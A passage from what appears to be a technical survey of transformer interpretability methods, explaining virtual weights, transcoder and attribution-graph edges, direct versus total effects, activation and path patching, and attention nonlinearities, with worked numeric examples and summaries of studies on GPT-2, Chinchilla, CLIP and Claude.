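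$$s_{ij} = \sum_k (x_i\cdot u_k)\,\sigma_k\,(v_k\cdot x_j).$$

The method discards the largest set of terms that add up to zero or less, and keeps the other terms, which are large and positive. When a head attends mainly to one token, 20 or fewer of the 64 terms usually remain, and often only two or three. The method then projects each earlier head's output onto only the directions that correspond to the remaining terms.

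This selection matters because most earlier heads write something into the directions that a later head reads. When Franco and Crovella used all 64 terms for two mover heads, many earlier heads scored highly and the ones known to matter did not stand out. With only the selected terms, inhibition head 8.6 stood out for both mover heads. But the duplicate-token head used a broad set of directions, which makes sense because it must recognise any repeated token. Induction heads also have to match arbitrary tokens, which may be why Merullo and colleagues found no dominant term for them.

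Franco and Crovella traced such connections backwards from three mover heads on 256 prompts. Among the most frequent connections, about half of the heads belonged to the circuit found by earlier researchers, and the trace recovered 69% of that circuit's heads. The earlier circuit may be incomplete, so this overlap is a limited test. When they removed the signal along an individual connection, the right name's lead over the wrong one nearly always shrank, and strengthening the signal increased the lead, even though these changes typically altered the length of the residual vector by less than 1%.

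Their method treats only heads as sources. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traces individual attention decisions in a related way but also includes token embeddings and MLP layers.

### Fixed weights and changing activations in transcoders

Virtual weights between neurons are easy to compute but hard to interpret when each neuron responds to several unrelated things. Sparse autoencoder features are clearer, but they have no fixed connection across an MLP layer. A feature before the layer affects one after it through many neurons, and how much each neuron passes on depends on the input.

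Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, avoid this problem by replacing the MLP layer with a transcoder. Feature $i$, with read direction $e_i$ and write direction $d_i$, has the activation

$$z_i = \text{ReLU}(e_i\cdot x + b_i),$$

where $b_i$ is a learned constant. If feature $j$ belongs to a later layer's transcoder, feature $i$ contributes

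$$z_i\,(d_i\cdot e_j)$$

to its input at the same position. This is the neuron formula again, with one part that depends on the input and one that doesn't. Attention heads between the layers add further routes. If a head gives weight $\alpha$ to the position where feature $i$ is active, the route through it contributes $\alpha\,z_i\,(W_{OV}d_i)\cdot e_j$, apart from normalisation.

To find a circuit, Dunefsky and colleagues start from one feature on one input and calculate the contribution of every earlier feature. They keep the few that contribute most, repeat the calculation for each, and keep only the most important paths. Merging the paths produces a graph that leads back towards the input tokens. They used this method on GPT-2 Small's "greater-than" circuit, which earlier researchers had studied. This search can miss a group of features that each contribute a little but together contribute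 a lot.

The last step back to the input requires only the weights. The method ranks the vocabulary's tokens by the dot product of their embeddings with a feature's read direction, much as Dar and colleagues did for neurons. For one feature in GPT-2 Small's first MLP layer, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". Dunefsky and colleagues inferred from this list, without looking at any example texts, that the feature generally responds to Polish surnames. The scores cover only the direct path from the embedding and omit anything the first attention layer brought from other tokens.

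These readings are useful only if the features make sense. In a blind comparison on a 410-million-parameter model, the researchers judged 41 of 50 random transcoder features interpretable, and 38 of 50 features from a sparse autoencoder. They concluded that transcoders make circuit analysis easier without making features less interpretable, although the sample was small and they judged the features themselves.

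### Edges in an attribution graph

Anthropic's attribution graphs extend this calculation to a whole model on one prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use cross-layer transcoders, whose features read the stream at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The nodes of a graph are active features, token embeddings, output logits, and error terms for whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce. The edge from source $s$ to target $t$ is

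$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s\to t}$ is a virtual weight that adds up all linear routes between them. A route can follow the residual stream, pass through one attention head, or pass through several in sequence.

The number of routes grows rapidly with depth, so calculating each one separately would be slow. Instead, the method carries the target's read direction backwards through the model, with the attention weights and normalisation scales fixed at their values from the run. At every earlier layer and position, this produces a vector that includes all the routes from there to the target. The dot product of that vector with a source's write direction is the virtual weight for what the source writes at that layer, and a cross-layer feature's total is the sum over the layers it writes to. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) explain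 in *circuit-tracer* that one backward pass gives the exact edges into a target from all of its sources.

To show this, we add an earlier token position and one attention head to the invented network. Let A be a feature with write direction $(4,2,0)$. At the current position its activation is 0.5, so it still writes $(2,1,0)$. At the earlier position its activation is 1, so it writes $(4,2,0)$. The head comes after A and before B. It attends with weight 0.4 to the current position and 0.6 to the earlier one, and its $W_{OV}$ maps any vector $(a,b,c)$ to $(0,\,0.5a,\,0)$.

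B's read direction is $(0,1,0)$. Carried backwards through $W_{OV}$, it becomes $(0.5,0,0)$, because the head turns the first entry of what it reads into something B can detect. At the current position, A can reach B both directly and through the head, so the combined vector is

$$(0,1,0) + 0.4\times(0.5,0,0) = (0.2,\,1,\,0).$$

Its dot product with A's write direction is $0.8 + 2 = 2.8$. At the earlier position, the only route is through the head, so the vector is $0.6\times(0.5,0,0) = (0.3,0,0)$ and the dot product is 1.2.

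| Source | Activation | Weight along the stream | Weight through the head | Total weight | Edge to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, current position | 0.5 | 2 | 0.8 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| A, earlier position | 1 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The embeddings contribute nothing, so the edges add up to 2.6. A forward pass gives the same number. The head writes $0.4\times(0,1,0) + 0.6\times(0,2,0) = (0,1.6,0)$, which changes the current stream from $(2,1,1)$ to $(2,2.6,1)$, and B's dot product with the new stream is 2.6. Like the simpler projection, the edges account only for B's input before the threshold and the ReLU.

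Ameisen and colleagues demonstrate the method on the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which an 18-layer model completes with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, starting from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". On each path, features for the word lead to features that promote its first letter in the right place, and then to features that promote "DAG". "National" has very little influence in the graph. They suspect that it matters mainly by affecting where heads attend, which the edges do not measure.

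A full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. Pruning with the default settings removes about 90% of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour the graph explains. The diagram of three paths is simpler still, because the researchers grouped similar features by hand and labelled the groups.

The graph also describes a model in which transcoder features have replaced the MLP neurons. With the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, this replacement model had the same top next token as the original in 50% of cases, on prompts chosen to exclude easy predictions. For an individual graph, Ameisen and colleagues add the missing error terms back so the outputs match exactly, but the two models may still reach them in different ways. To test this, they changed features in the original model and compared the effects with those the graph predicted. The effects generally agreed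 in direction and pattern, with some deviations.

### Wired together, or active together

A virtual weight indicates whether the model connects two units at all, across every possible input, while an edge measures how much the source contributed on one input. The two can rank sources differently. For example, a source with a weight of 5 and an activation of 0.1 contributes 0.5, while one with a weight of 0.4 and an activation of 10 contributes 4.

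When a route passes through attention, even the weight depends partly on the input. In the example above, A's weight of 2 along the stream is the same for every input, but the 0.8 through the head depends on where the head attends. If the head attended only to the earlier position, A's total weight at the current position would fall from 2.8 to 2, and its weight at the earlier position would rise from 1.2 to 2.

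Results from one input are difficult to generalise. In an example from Dunefsky and colleagues, an experiment shows that a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature on one input. This doesn't show whether English surnames would activate it too, or whether the Polish feature always does. Averaging over many inputs gives a more general answer, but hides which connections mattered on any particular input. The fixed weights help answer the question about English surnames, because they show every feature that could drive the later one.

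A strong connection in the weights may have little effect on a given task. When Merullo and colleagues searched GPT-2 Small for heads that feed mover head 9.9, the strongest connection came from head 8.3, which earlier work on the name task had not identified. Deleting the term responsible for this connection changed the attention difference between the two names by less than 0.01. Head 8.3 attends to nouns that suit a recent verb, giving them about 35% of its attention, compared with 5% for unsuitable nouns. On other texts, adding a large multiple of its signal raised the mover head's attention to the same word only from 9% to 12% on average, and the effect was inconsistent.

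Attention scores depend on both the query and the key side being active. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits a model's weight matrices into smaller parts and describes one query part that activates strongly on forms of the verb "to be". On some of these forms, it has no causal importance despite its high activation. It can affect attention only through a key part that is both strongly connected to it in the weights and active at an earlier token. The study therefore distinguishes static interaction strength from data-dependent interaction strength.

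For transcoder features, Ameisen and colleagues found that the global weights were often harder to interpret than the graphs, because superposition creates sizeable connections between many unrelated features. They could still use the weights to work out how the model adds small numbers.

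## Direct, indirect and total effects

A virtual weight or an edge describes what one component contributes to another's input. To find out how much a component affects the model's output, researchers replace that component's output and run the model again. The measured effect depends on which later components they allow to change as a result.

### Three effects in the small network

A component's output reaches a token's score along the residual stream, and it can also change what later components write. Let $c$ be the output and $c'$ the vector that a researcher puts in its place. Let $M(c)$ stand for everything the later components write when they read $c$, and let $Y(c, M(c))$ be the token's score. The three effects are

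$$\begin{aligned}
\text{total} &= Y(c, M(c)) - Y(c', M(c')),\\
\text{direct} &= Y(c, M(c)) - Y(c', M(c)),\\
\text{indirect} &= Y(c, M(c)) - Y(c, M(c')).
\end{aligned}$$

The total effect is the change in the output when everything downstream responds to the replacement. The direct effect is the change when only the unembedding receives the replacement and the later components keep their outputs from the original run. The indirect effect is the change when only the later components receive the replacement.

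In the invented network, component A writes $(2,1,0)$ and token T scores 3.5. Replacing A's output with zero gives these results:

| Effect measured | Unembedding receives from A | B receives from A | T's score | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | (0, 0, 0) | (2, 1, 0) | 1.5 | 2 |
| Indirect | (2, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 2 | 1.5 |
| Total | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 3.5 |

Removing A lowers T's score by 3.5 points, of which 2 are direct and 1.5 pass through B. The two parts add up to the total because T's score is a plain sum. In a real model they may not, since the final normalisation depends on everything in the stream.

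Direct logit attribution gives the direct effect without a second run. If B's output is unchanged, replacing $c$ with $c'$ lowers T's score by the dot product of $c - c'$ with T's read direction. If $c'$ is zero, this equals A's attribution of 2. The same holds in a real model as long as the normalisation scale stays at its observed value. Direct logit attribution cannot give the other 1.5 points, which depend on B's weights and threshold.

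Unlike total effects, direct effects add up to the output score. In the invented network, A's direct effect of 2 and B's of 1.5 add up to T's score of 3.5. Their total effects are 3.5 and 1.5, which add up to 5 because the 1.5 points that pass from A through B count toward both.

### Ablation, patching and the choice of replacement

Ablation replaces a component's output with a fixed vector, usually zero or the component's average over a set of inputs. Activation patching takes the replacement from a run on another input. Both methods measure total effects, because the model recomputes everything downstream. The replacement can change the result completely, as three invented replacements for A's output show.

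| Replacement for A's output | T's new score | Direct | Indirect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero: (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 2 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Average: (1, 1, 0) | 2.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| From another input: (−1, 2, 0) | 3.5 | 3 | −3 | 0 |

Replacing A's output with its average leaves the second entry unchanged on this input, so B's output doesn't change and the indirect effect is zero. When the replacement comes from another input, A's direct and indirect effects cancel, and a researcher who measured only the total effect would conclude that A does nothing.

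*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) first identified the heads behind the name task in GPT-2 Small. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on an earlier component's average output as a constant. Mean ablation keeps that constant and removes only what varies across the averaged inputs, so the choice of inputs matters. One name always appears twice in the name task, so an average over ordinary prompts would preserve the information that a name is repeated, which the model uses to do the task. Wang and colleagues instead averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, separately for each sentence template so that a given position always had the same grammatical role.

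Patching between two prompts can go in either direction. Noising starts from the prompt of interest and inserts a value from a contrasting prompt, while denoising does the reverse. The two can produce different effect sizes for the same component. Suppose that on a contrasting prompt A writes nothing and the embedding is $(0,-1,1)$, so T scores 0. Noising removes A's output from the original run, and T drops from 3.5 to 0. Denoising inserts A's original output, $(2,1,0)$, into the contrasting run, which makes the stream $(2,0,1)$. B's input is then 0, below its threshold, so T rises only from 0 to 2.

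*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) derives this difference in general. It treats the change of prompt as the cause and the patched component as one route for the effect. Denoising measures the effect that the component transmits alone. Noising measures that effect plus an interaction term, which here is the 1.5 points that require both A's output and the original embedding. An importance score from patching is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher reports whether it came from noising or denoising.

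### Patching a single path

Unlike ablation and activation patching, path patching can separate a component's direct effect from its indirect effects, because it changes only what the component sends to chosen receivers. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) explains that path patching builds on causal mediation analysis, a method for dividing a cause's effect among the routes it takes. Wang and colleagues' procedure needs a sender head, one or more receivers, and two prompts.

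1. Run the model on both prompts and store every activation.
2. Start a new run on the original prompt. Fix every head's output at its original value, except the sender's, which takes its value from the other prompt.
3. Let the MLP layers and normalisation recompute.
4. Record what the receivers would now read. A receiver can be a later head's query, key or value, or the final residual stream.
5. Run the original prompt once more with the recorded values at the receivers, let everything after them respond, and measure the change in the output.

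When the receiver is the final residual stream, Wang and colleagues call the result the head's direct effect. Their definition is broader than the one above because the MLP layers recompute in step 3. Component B acts as an MLP neuron, so with a zero replacement their procedure would give A a direct effect of 3.5 on T, while the projection gives 2. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) makes the choice of what to freeze explicit by defining path patching in terms of senders, receivers and frozen variables. With A as the sender and the final stream as the receiver, A's effect is 2 if B is frozen and 3.5 if nothing is.

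### Heads that name and heads that steer

In the name task, the model has to complete a sentence with the name that has appeared only once, such as "Mary" when "John" has appeared twice. Across 100,000 examples, GPT-2 Small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the average difference was 3.56. Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to 26 attention heads by working backwards from the output.

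"Interpretability in the Wild" began by patching the path from each head to the final residual stream. Only a few heads, all in the last layers, had a large effect. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, the name mover heads, lowered the right name's logit lead over the other name, and patching 10.7 and 11.10 raised it. The name mover heads gave the right name 59% of their attention on average.

The vocabulary projection describes the function of these heads well. The more a mover head attended to a name, the further its output extended along that name's unembedding vector, with a correlation above 0.81. Wang and colleagues also took the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP layer, passed it through the head's $W_{OV}$, and unembedded the result. The name was among the top five tokens in more than 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

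Wang and colleagues then asked what determines where the mover heads attend, and patched the paths from earlier heads into the movers' queries. Four heads had notable effects through these paths: 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, the inhibition heads. When all four paths were patched at once, the movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The inhibition heads did not have a large direct effect on the scores, so a ranking by direct effect would place them low.

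The total effect of these four heads can be very large, but it depends on what replaces their outputs. Wang and colleagues took the heads' outputs from altered sentences, inserted them into the original run and let everything downstream respond. When the altered sentence reversed the roles of the two names, the right name's lead went from 3.55 to −3.16, a total effect of 6.7 points. The model then preferred the wrong name almost as strongly as it had preferred the right one. When the altered sentence used random names in the same positions, the lead fell only to 2.45, a total effect of 1.1 points. The heads send both the identity and the position of the name to avoid, and random names change only the identity, leaving the more important position signal intact.

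The position information comes from earlier heads, some of which attend from the second "John" to the first, and others to the word after the first. These heads feed the inhibition heads and influence the prediction through two later sets of heads. Even so, patching their outputs with altered positions had at least 88% of the total effect of patching the inhibition heads.

An experiment by Wang and colleagues supports this account. If the model picks the right name by ruling out the repeated one, it should make more errors when both names are repeated. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause. The right name's average lead fell to 1.23 points, and the model scored the wrong name higher in 23.4% of cases, compared with 0.4% when the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead.

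Although the model kept 87% of the lead with every head outside the circuit mean-ablated, the circuit is incomplete. An automatic search found sets of heads whose removal had effects on the circuit and the full model that differed by up to 3.09 points. Some of the circuit's 26 heads are backups, which copy names mainly when the usual movers are missing. Wang and colleagues also left the MLP layers untouched, but the model cannot do the task without the MLPs after the first layer. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses the task as a test case, looking for signs of failure in GPT-2 Small's activations when the model gets the name wrong.

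### Forty-five components in Chinchilla

GPT-2 Small has few enough heads to patch one at a time. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tried similar methods on Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. Chinchilla has 80 layers, each with 64 heads and an MLP, for a total of 5,200 components at each token position. They studied how the model picks the letter A, B, C or D in multiple-choice questions on six subjects where it does well.

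They first estimated each component's direct effect by projecting its output onto the four letters and subtracting the average over the four, so that a component counted only if it favoured one letter over the others. For each of 128 prompts, they took all the outputs and the final normalisation scale from a single run. Forty-five components (32 heads and 13 MLP layers) accounted for 80% of the positive direct effect on the correct letter.

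Lieberum and colleagues then measured the total effect of each of the 45 components by replacing its output with the one it produced on a prompt that had a different correct answer, patching one component at a time. They write that the total effect "seems to track the direct only somewhat". The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects. Head 18 in layer 24 had a small direct effect and a large total effect.

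Lieberum and colleagues used path patching to explain the head in layer 24. It attends from the end of the prompt to the text of the correct answer. Its output enters the queries of later heads, which then attend to the matching letter and raise that letter's score. The inhibition heads affect the mover heads in roughly the same way. Lieberum and colleagues found no explanation for the two components with small total effects. They suggest that later parts of the model may weaken scores that are too strong, or that mixing activations from two prompts has unintended effects.

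The total effects were also erratic. One head had a median total effect of zero but a substantial effect on some prompts. Nearly all 45 components had a negative total effect when the correct answer was B, and Lieberum and colleagues could not explain why. They had considered using total effects to remove false positives from the list but decided against it.

Patching all 45 components together recovered most of the model's performance on these questions, which is good evidence that the projection had found the components that deliver the answer. It is little evidence of how many others work indirectly, because only components with a relatively high direct effect were patched individually. A head with no direct effect would have been left out, however much it influenced other components.

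### Neurons that act through later attention

In some models, such as CLIP, nearly all the neurons are in that position. CLIP is an OpenAI model that maps images and text into a shared space, where a picture of a dog is placed near the words "a photo of a dog". Its image encoder is a transformer that divides the picture into patches and takes its output from one extra token. The direct effect of the MLP layers on this output is nearly constant across images. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, add that ablating a single neuron reveals little too, because many neurons encode the same concept and the others make up for the loss.

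They therefore followed each neuron's output through the later attention heads before projecting it. Suppose neuron $n$ has activation $p_i$ at position $i$ and write direction $w$. A later head $h$ gives position $i$ the attention weight $a_i^h$, and a matrix $P$ maps the final state into the shared space. Leaving normalisation aside, the second-order effect is

$$\phi_n = \sum_h \sum_i \left(p_i\,a_i^h\right)\left(P\,W_{OV}^h\,w\right),$$

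with the first sum over all heads in later layers. The first bracket depends on the image and the second only on the weights. If a neuron has activation 2 on a patch, a head gives that patch 0.3 of its attention, and the second bracket extends 4 units along the direction for "ship", that route contributes $2\times0.3\times4 = 2.4$ towards "ship". The calculation covers routes that pass through exactly one attention layer. It leaves out later MLP layers, chains of heads, and any effect on where the heads attend.

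Gandelsman and colleagues compared two ways of ablating all the neurons in layer 9 of a 12-layer CLIP model. When they replaced the neurons' activations with averages and let the change affect the rest of the model, it classified 52.3% of test images correctly. When they averaged out only the second-order effects, accuracy was 29.6%. They call the first an ablation of the "indirect effect", but in the terms used here it measures the total effect. They attribute the gap to self-repair, in which later computation makes up for the missing neurons. That is plausible, but averaging out only the second-order effects also leaves every later component running on inputs that still contain the neurons' normal outputs, a mixture the intact model never produces.

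The second-order effects were easier to describe. Each neuron's effect was significant for fewer than 2% of images, and a single direction explained 48.2% of its variance, compared with 11% for the total effect. Replacing every neuron's second-order effect in a layer with its one-direction approximation barely changed accuracy. Gandelsman and colleagues then described the directions in words. One neuron's description included "snowy" and "frost", and others combined unrelated concepts such as ships and cars. To test these combinations, they generated images containing objects that share neurons with the wrong class, and these images often fooled the model.

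### Following the path before reading the vocabulary

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) use this approach to criticize vocabulary projections in general. They rewrite a trained transformer as a program in RASP, a small programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. The program has a separate variable for each path through the model, and they use causal interventions to delete the parts that make no difference. For a four-layer model that finds the most frequent character in a string, this reduced the program from more than 16 million lines to three.

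The surviving paths show how each component reaches the output. If an MLP layer acts through a later head, Huang and colleagues multiply its output by that head's $W_{OV}$ before unembedding it. If the path ends in an attention score, they examine which pairs of queries and keys score highly, without using the vocabulary. They argue that unembedding such a component's output directly captures a side effect and produces an "illusory" interpretation. They add that many studies justify such interpretations only by how plausible the results look.

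Suppose A in the invented network writes $(0,\,1,\,0.2)$ instead of $(2,1,0)$. Its projection is then 0 for T and 0.2 for S, so A appears to promote S. But B still reads 1 from A and adds 1.5 to T.

| | T's score | S's score |
|---|---|---|
| Without A | 0 | 1 |
| A's direct effect | 0 | +0.2 |
| A's effect through B | +1.5 | 0 |
| With A | 1.5 | 1.2 |

A changes the model's prediction from S to T, the opposite of what the projection suggests. A does add 0.2 points to S directly, but it works mainly through B.

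Lieberum and colleagues had already used the same remedy on part of Chinchilla. To find out what determines which letter the letter-selecting heads raise, they passed earlier outputs through those heads' $W_{OV}$ matrices before unembedding them. MLP layers, mostly after layer 15, supplied nearly all of the relevant information, and the layers that mattered differed from head to head. Unembedding the same outputs directly would have left out the effect of the heads that read them.

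The remedy requires knowing the path, and finding the path takes the interventions that a projection is meant to make unnecessary. Huang and colleagues replaced the normalisation with a linear step in small models trained on single tasks such as sorting and copying. Their programs describing these models usually matched the original when the model could handle inputs longer than those it had trained on, and failed when it could not. They think it unlikely that a simple program could describe a whole language model, though one might describe how the model handles particular tasks. Following a path can also go wrong when a head averages several positions and an MLP layer then processes the average, because the effect of each position is no longer separate. Huang and colleagues' software warns the user when this happens.

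The criticism applies when a projection is used to describe a component's function. The projection correctly measures the component's direct effect, which for some components is nearly the whole effect. For example, the last MLP layer affects the output only directly, because only the normalisation and the unembedding come after it.

The other argument for projection is that it takes less compute than patching. A single run gives the direct effect of all 5,200 of Chinchilla's components at the final position. Patching them one at a time would take 5,200 more runs for each prompt, or about 666,000 for the 128 prompts that Lieberum and colleagues used, although gradient approximations can reduce this. Projection can therefore narrow the search to a few dozen candidates, which is few enough to patch. Patching will reveal whether the rest of the model cancels a candidate's direct effect, but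 it will miss any component that the projection left out. To find the heads that influence the others, a researcher has to trace back from the candidates through their queries, keys and values, as Wang and colleagues did.

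## Why a projection does not give the later component's response

Projecting a component's output onto the read direction of a later neuron or head gives the change in the later component's input. The change in its output also depends on its other inputs and on the function it applies to them. This does not matter for the unembedding, because a token's score is a dot product once the normalisation scale is fixed. But MLP neurons and attention heads are nonlinear, so a large projection may produce no response.

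### Thresholds and gates

Suppose component B in the invented network has a threshold of 1.5 instead of 0.5. Component A still writes $(2,1,0)$, and its dot product with B's read direction is still 1. But $1 - 1.5$ is negative, so B writes nothing.

| B's threshold | A's projection onto B | B adds to T | T's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

A threshold also makes it impossible to divide B's output fairly among its sources. If the threshold stays at 1.5 and another early component writes $(0,1,0)$, B's input becomes 2 and B adds 1.5 to T. The projections correctly attribute half of that input to each source. But removing either source stops B from writing to T, so each has an effect of 1.5 through B. These effects add up to 3, twice what B wrote.

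A neuron or feature sometimes matters because it is inactive. Ameisen and colleagues found that features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features in a language model. When the model gives a wrong answer about a person, the reason may be that something suppressed these "can't answer" features. An attribution graph shows only active features, so by default it omits the inactive features and whatever suppressed them. They found the suppressed features by comparing prompts about a known person, Michael Jordan, with prompts about an invented one, Michael Batkin.

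In most current language models the neurons have two read directions. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, write such a neuron's output as

$$g(x\cdot w_G)\,(x\cdot w_U)\,w_D,$$

where $w_G$ and $w_U$ are the read directions, $w_D$ is the write direction and $g$ is a smooth function that is close to zero for very negative inputs. The first factor acts as a gate on the second. If an earlier component adds 1 to $x\cdot w_U$ alone, the neuron's activation rises by 3 when the gate's value is 3, and by 0.1 when it is 0.1. The projection onto $w_U$ is 1 in both cases.

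### From attention scores to attention weights

An attention score is also a product of a query and a key. Suppose an earlier component adds 1 to one entry of a head's query. The score for a given position rises by 2 if the matching entry of that position's key is 2, falls by 2 if it is −2, and stays the same if it is 0. The earlier component's effect on the score therefore depends on the key.

In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found a clear example in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model. They asked it whether a banana is yellow and then whether it is red. In one group of heads, "banana" features on the key side raise the attention score when the query comes from "yellow" and lower it when the query comes from "red". A second group does the reverse. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of these heads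 changed the model's answer from "Yes" to "No".

Even a known change in a score doesn't determine the change in attention, because the softmax compares the scores of all positions. Scores of 2 and 0 give weights of 0.88 and 0.12. Adding 5 to both gives scores of 7 and 5, and the weights don't change:

$$\frac{e^{2+5}}{e^{2+5}+e^{0+5}} = \frac{e^{2}}{e^{2}+e^{0}} = 0.88.$$

If an earlier component's contribution to a head's query has the same dot product with every key, it does not affect the attention pattern, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the softmax output unchanged. For example, many heads add the same vector to all their keys, and whatever the earlier component adds to the scores through that vector is equal at every position. To judge a contribution to one position's score, a researcher therefore has to compare it with the contributions to the other positions'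 scores, much as one centres logits before reading them.

The weights also saturate. With two positions, the first position's weight depends only on the difference between the scores, and it flattens out as the difference grows. Consider an earlier component that contributes 3 to the difference:

| Score difference | Weight | Difference without the component | Weight without it |
|---|---|---|---|
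| 2 | 0.88 | −1 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 5 | 0.993 |

The projection is 3 in both rows, but removing the component eliminates most of the attention in the first row and almost none in the second.

A shift in attention then has to change what the head writes. Let $v_j$ be the value at position $j$, $\alpha_j$ its weight and $o = \sum_j \alpha_j v_j$ the weighted average. A small change in the score $s_j$ changes this average at the rate

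$$\frac{\partial o}{\partial s_j} = \alpha_j\,(v_j - o).$$

If all positions hold the same value, $v_j - o$ is zero everywhere, and the head writes the same vector wherever it attends.

### What attribution graphs hold fixed

The attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues avoid most of these nonlinearities by using transcoder features and holding attention weights and normalisation scales fixed. The path from one feature's activation to the next feature's input then involves only fixed multiplications and additions, so the edges into a feature add up exactly to its input before the threshold is applied.

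This exactness applies only to the substitute model. Ameisen and colleagues compare that model to a Taylor approximation, which closely matches a function near one point and becomes less accurate farther away.

Edges computed with fixed attention weights can leave out part of a component's effect. In the version of the invented network with two token positions and an attention head, A had an edge to B of 1.4 from the current position and 1.2 from the earlier one, and B's input was 2.6. Suppose A's output at the current position also makes the head attend to the earlier one, and that without it the head would attend only to the current position. Removing A at the current position then lowers B's input from 2.6 to 0, because the head no longer reads the earlier position and there is nothing to move from the current one. The edge from the current position accounts for only 1.4 of this drop,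 and the graph attributes the other 1.2 to the earlier position.

Ameisen and colleagues report many real prompts where this omission makes their graphs "essentially useless". One is "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph has strong edges from the first "Sally" to the prediction, but does not show why the model attended to that word. Another prompt is a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with three options. The graph traces the answer "B" back to the letter B in the list, but omits the step in which the model picks out 1945.

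The researchers also measured how well the graphs predict changes in the original model. The graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another, counting all paths between them, had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature. When they made the same change in both models, the resulting changes one layer later had similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew over further layers. The sizes of the effects diverged much more than the directions, and the researchers suspect that the fixed normalisation scales are the cause.

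*DifFRACT* (2026), which builds attribution graphs for an image generator, also treats the attention weights as constants and leaves explaining them to future work.

### Adding attention to the graphs

Kamath and colleagues extended the graphs to cover attention. They first use sparse autoencoders to write the residual stream at each position as a sum of features. Let feature $m$ have activation $a_m$ and direction $f_m$ at the query position, and let feature $n$ have activation $b_n$ and direction $f_n$ at the key position. Leaving aside constants and the part that the autoencoders fail to rebuild, the score is

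$$s = \sum_m \sum_n a_m\,b_n\,(f_m^\top W_{QK}\,f_n).$$

Each term belongs to a pair of features, and the terms add up to the score. With 100 active features at each position, one head has 10,000 terms for a single pair of positions. The method therefore also calculates how much each head contributes to each edge in the graph, so researchers know which heads to examine.

For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, a small set of heads carries the edges from "Sally" to the prediction. Their score comes partly from features for names of aunts and uncles and partly from features for names in general. Removing the aunt-and-uncle features from these heads' keys, without changing what the heads copied, made the model stop repeating "Sally" and predict generic names for aunts. For the question about the war, the relevant heads attend to text where a "correct answer" feature is active, more strongly when the prompt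 calls for a multiple-choice answer. How the model computes that feature remained unclear, because much of the input from other tokens was in the unexplained part.

The extension explains attention scores but does not directly explain attention weights. To understand why a head attended to one position, a researcher may need to know what lowered the scores of the others, which still requires manual inspection. Switching to sparse autoencoders keeps each edge from passing through long chains of heads, but the edges now cross the original MLP layers, so they are no longer linear there and may hold only for the prompt being studied.

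Other work approaches the same problem by analyzing the attention head. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) divides attention scores among features and measures how much of each score the features leave unexplained. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) looks for the low-dimensional signals in the residual stream that cause a head to attend to a particular token.

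Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, changed the model instead. They trained GPT-2 further with a penalty on the number of token pairs between which attention moves information, until only 0.22% of pairs remained in use. The model's prediction loss rose only from 3.48 to about 3.50. Over ten attribution graphs, explaining 90% of an edge took on average 16.1 times fewer query-key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads than in the ordinary model. On the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads accounted for 80% of the connection from "large" to "small", compared with more than forty in the ordinary model. Features for both "opposite" and "large" drove the five heads' keys. Attention is much easier to trace in the retrained model, but that model may not solve the task the way the original does.

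### Using the slope instead

Attribution patching takes another approach. It lets the attention weights and neurons respond, but assumes that each continues to respond at its current rate. Let $c$ be a component's output on one prompt, $c'$ its output on another and $Y$ the score of interest. The estimated effect of replacing $c$ with $c'$ is

$$\hat I = (c' - c)\cdot\frac{\partial Y}{\partial c}.$$

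The gradient $\partial Y/\partial c$ replaces a fixed read direction. It combines the direct route to the output with all the indirect routes, each weighted by the slopes along it. One backward pass gives this gradient for every component, so two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to estimate all their effects. Exact activation patching needs a separate run for each component. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out in *AtP* that a 1,024-token prompt has 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla.

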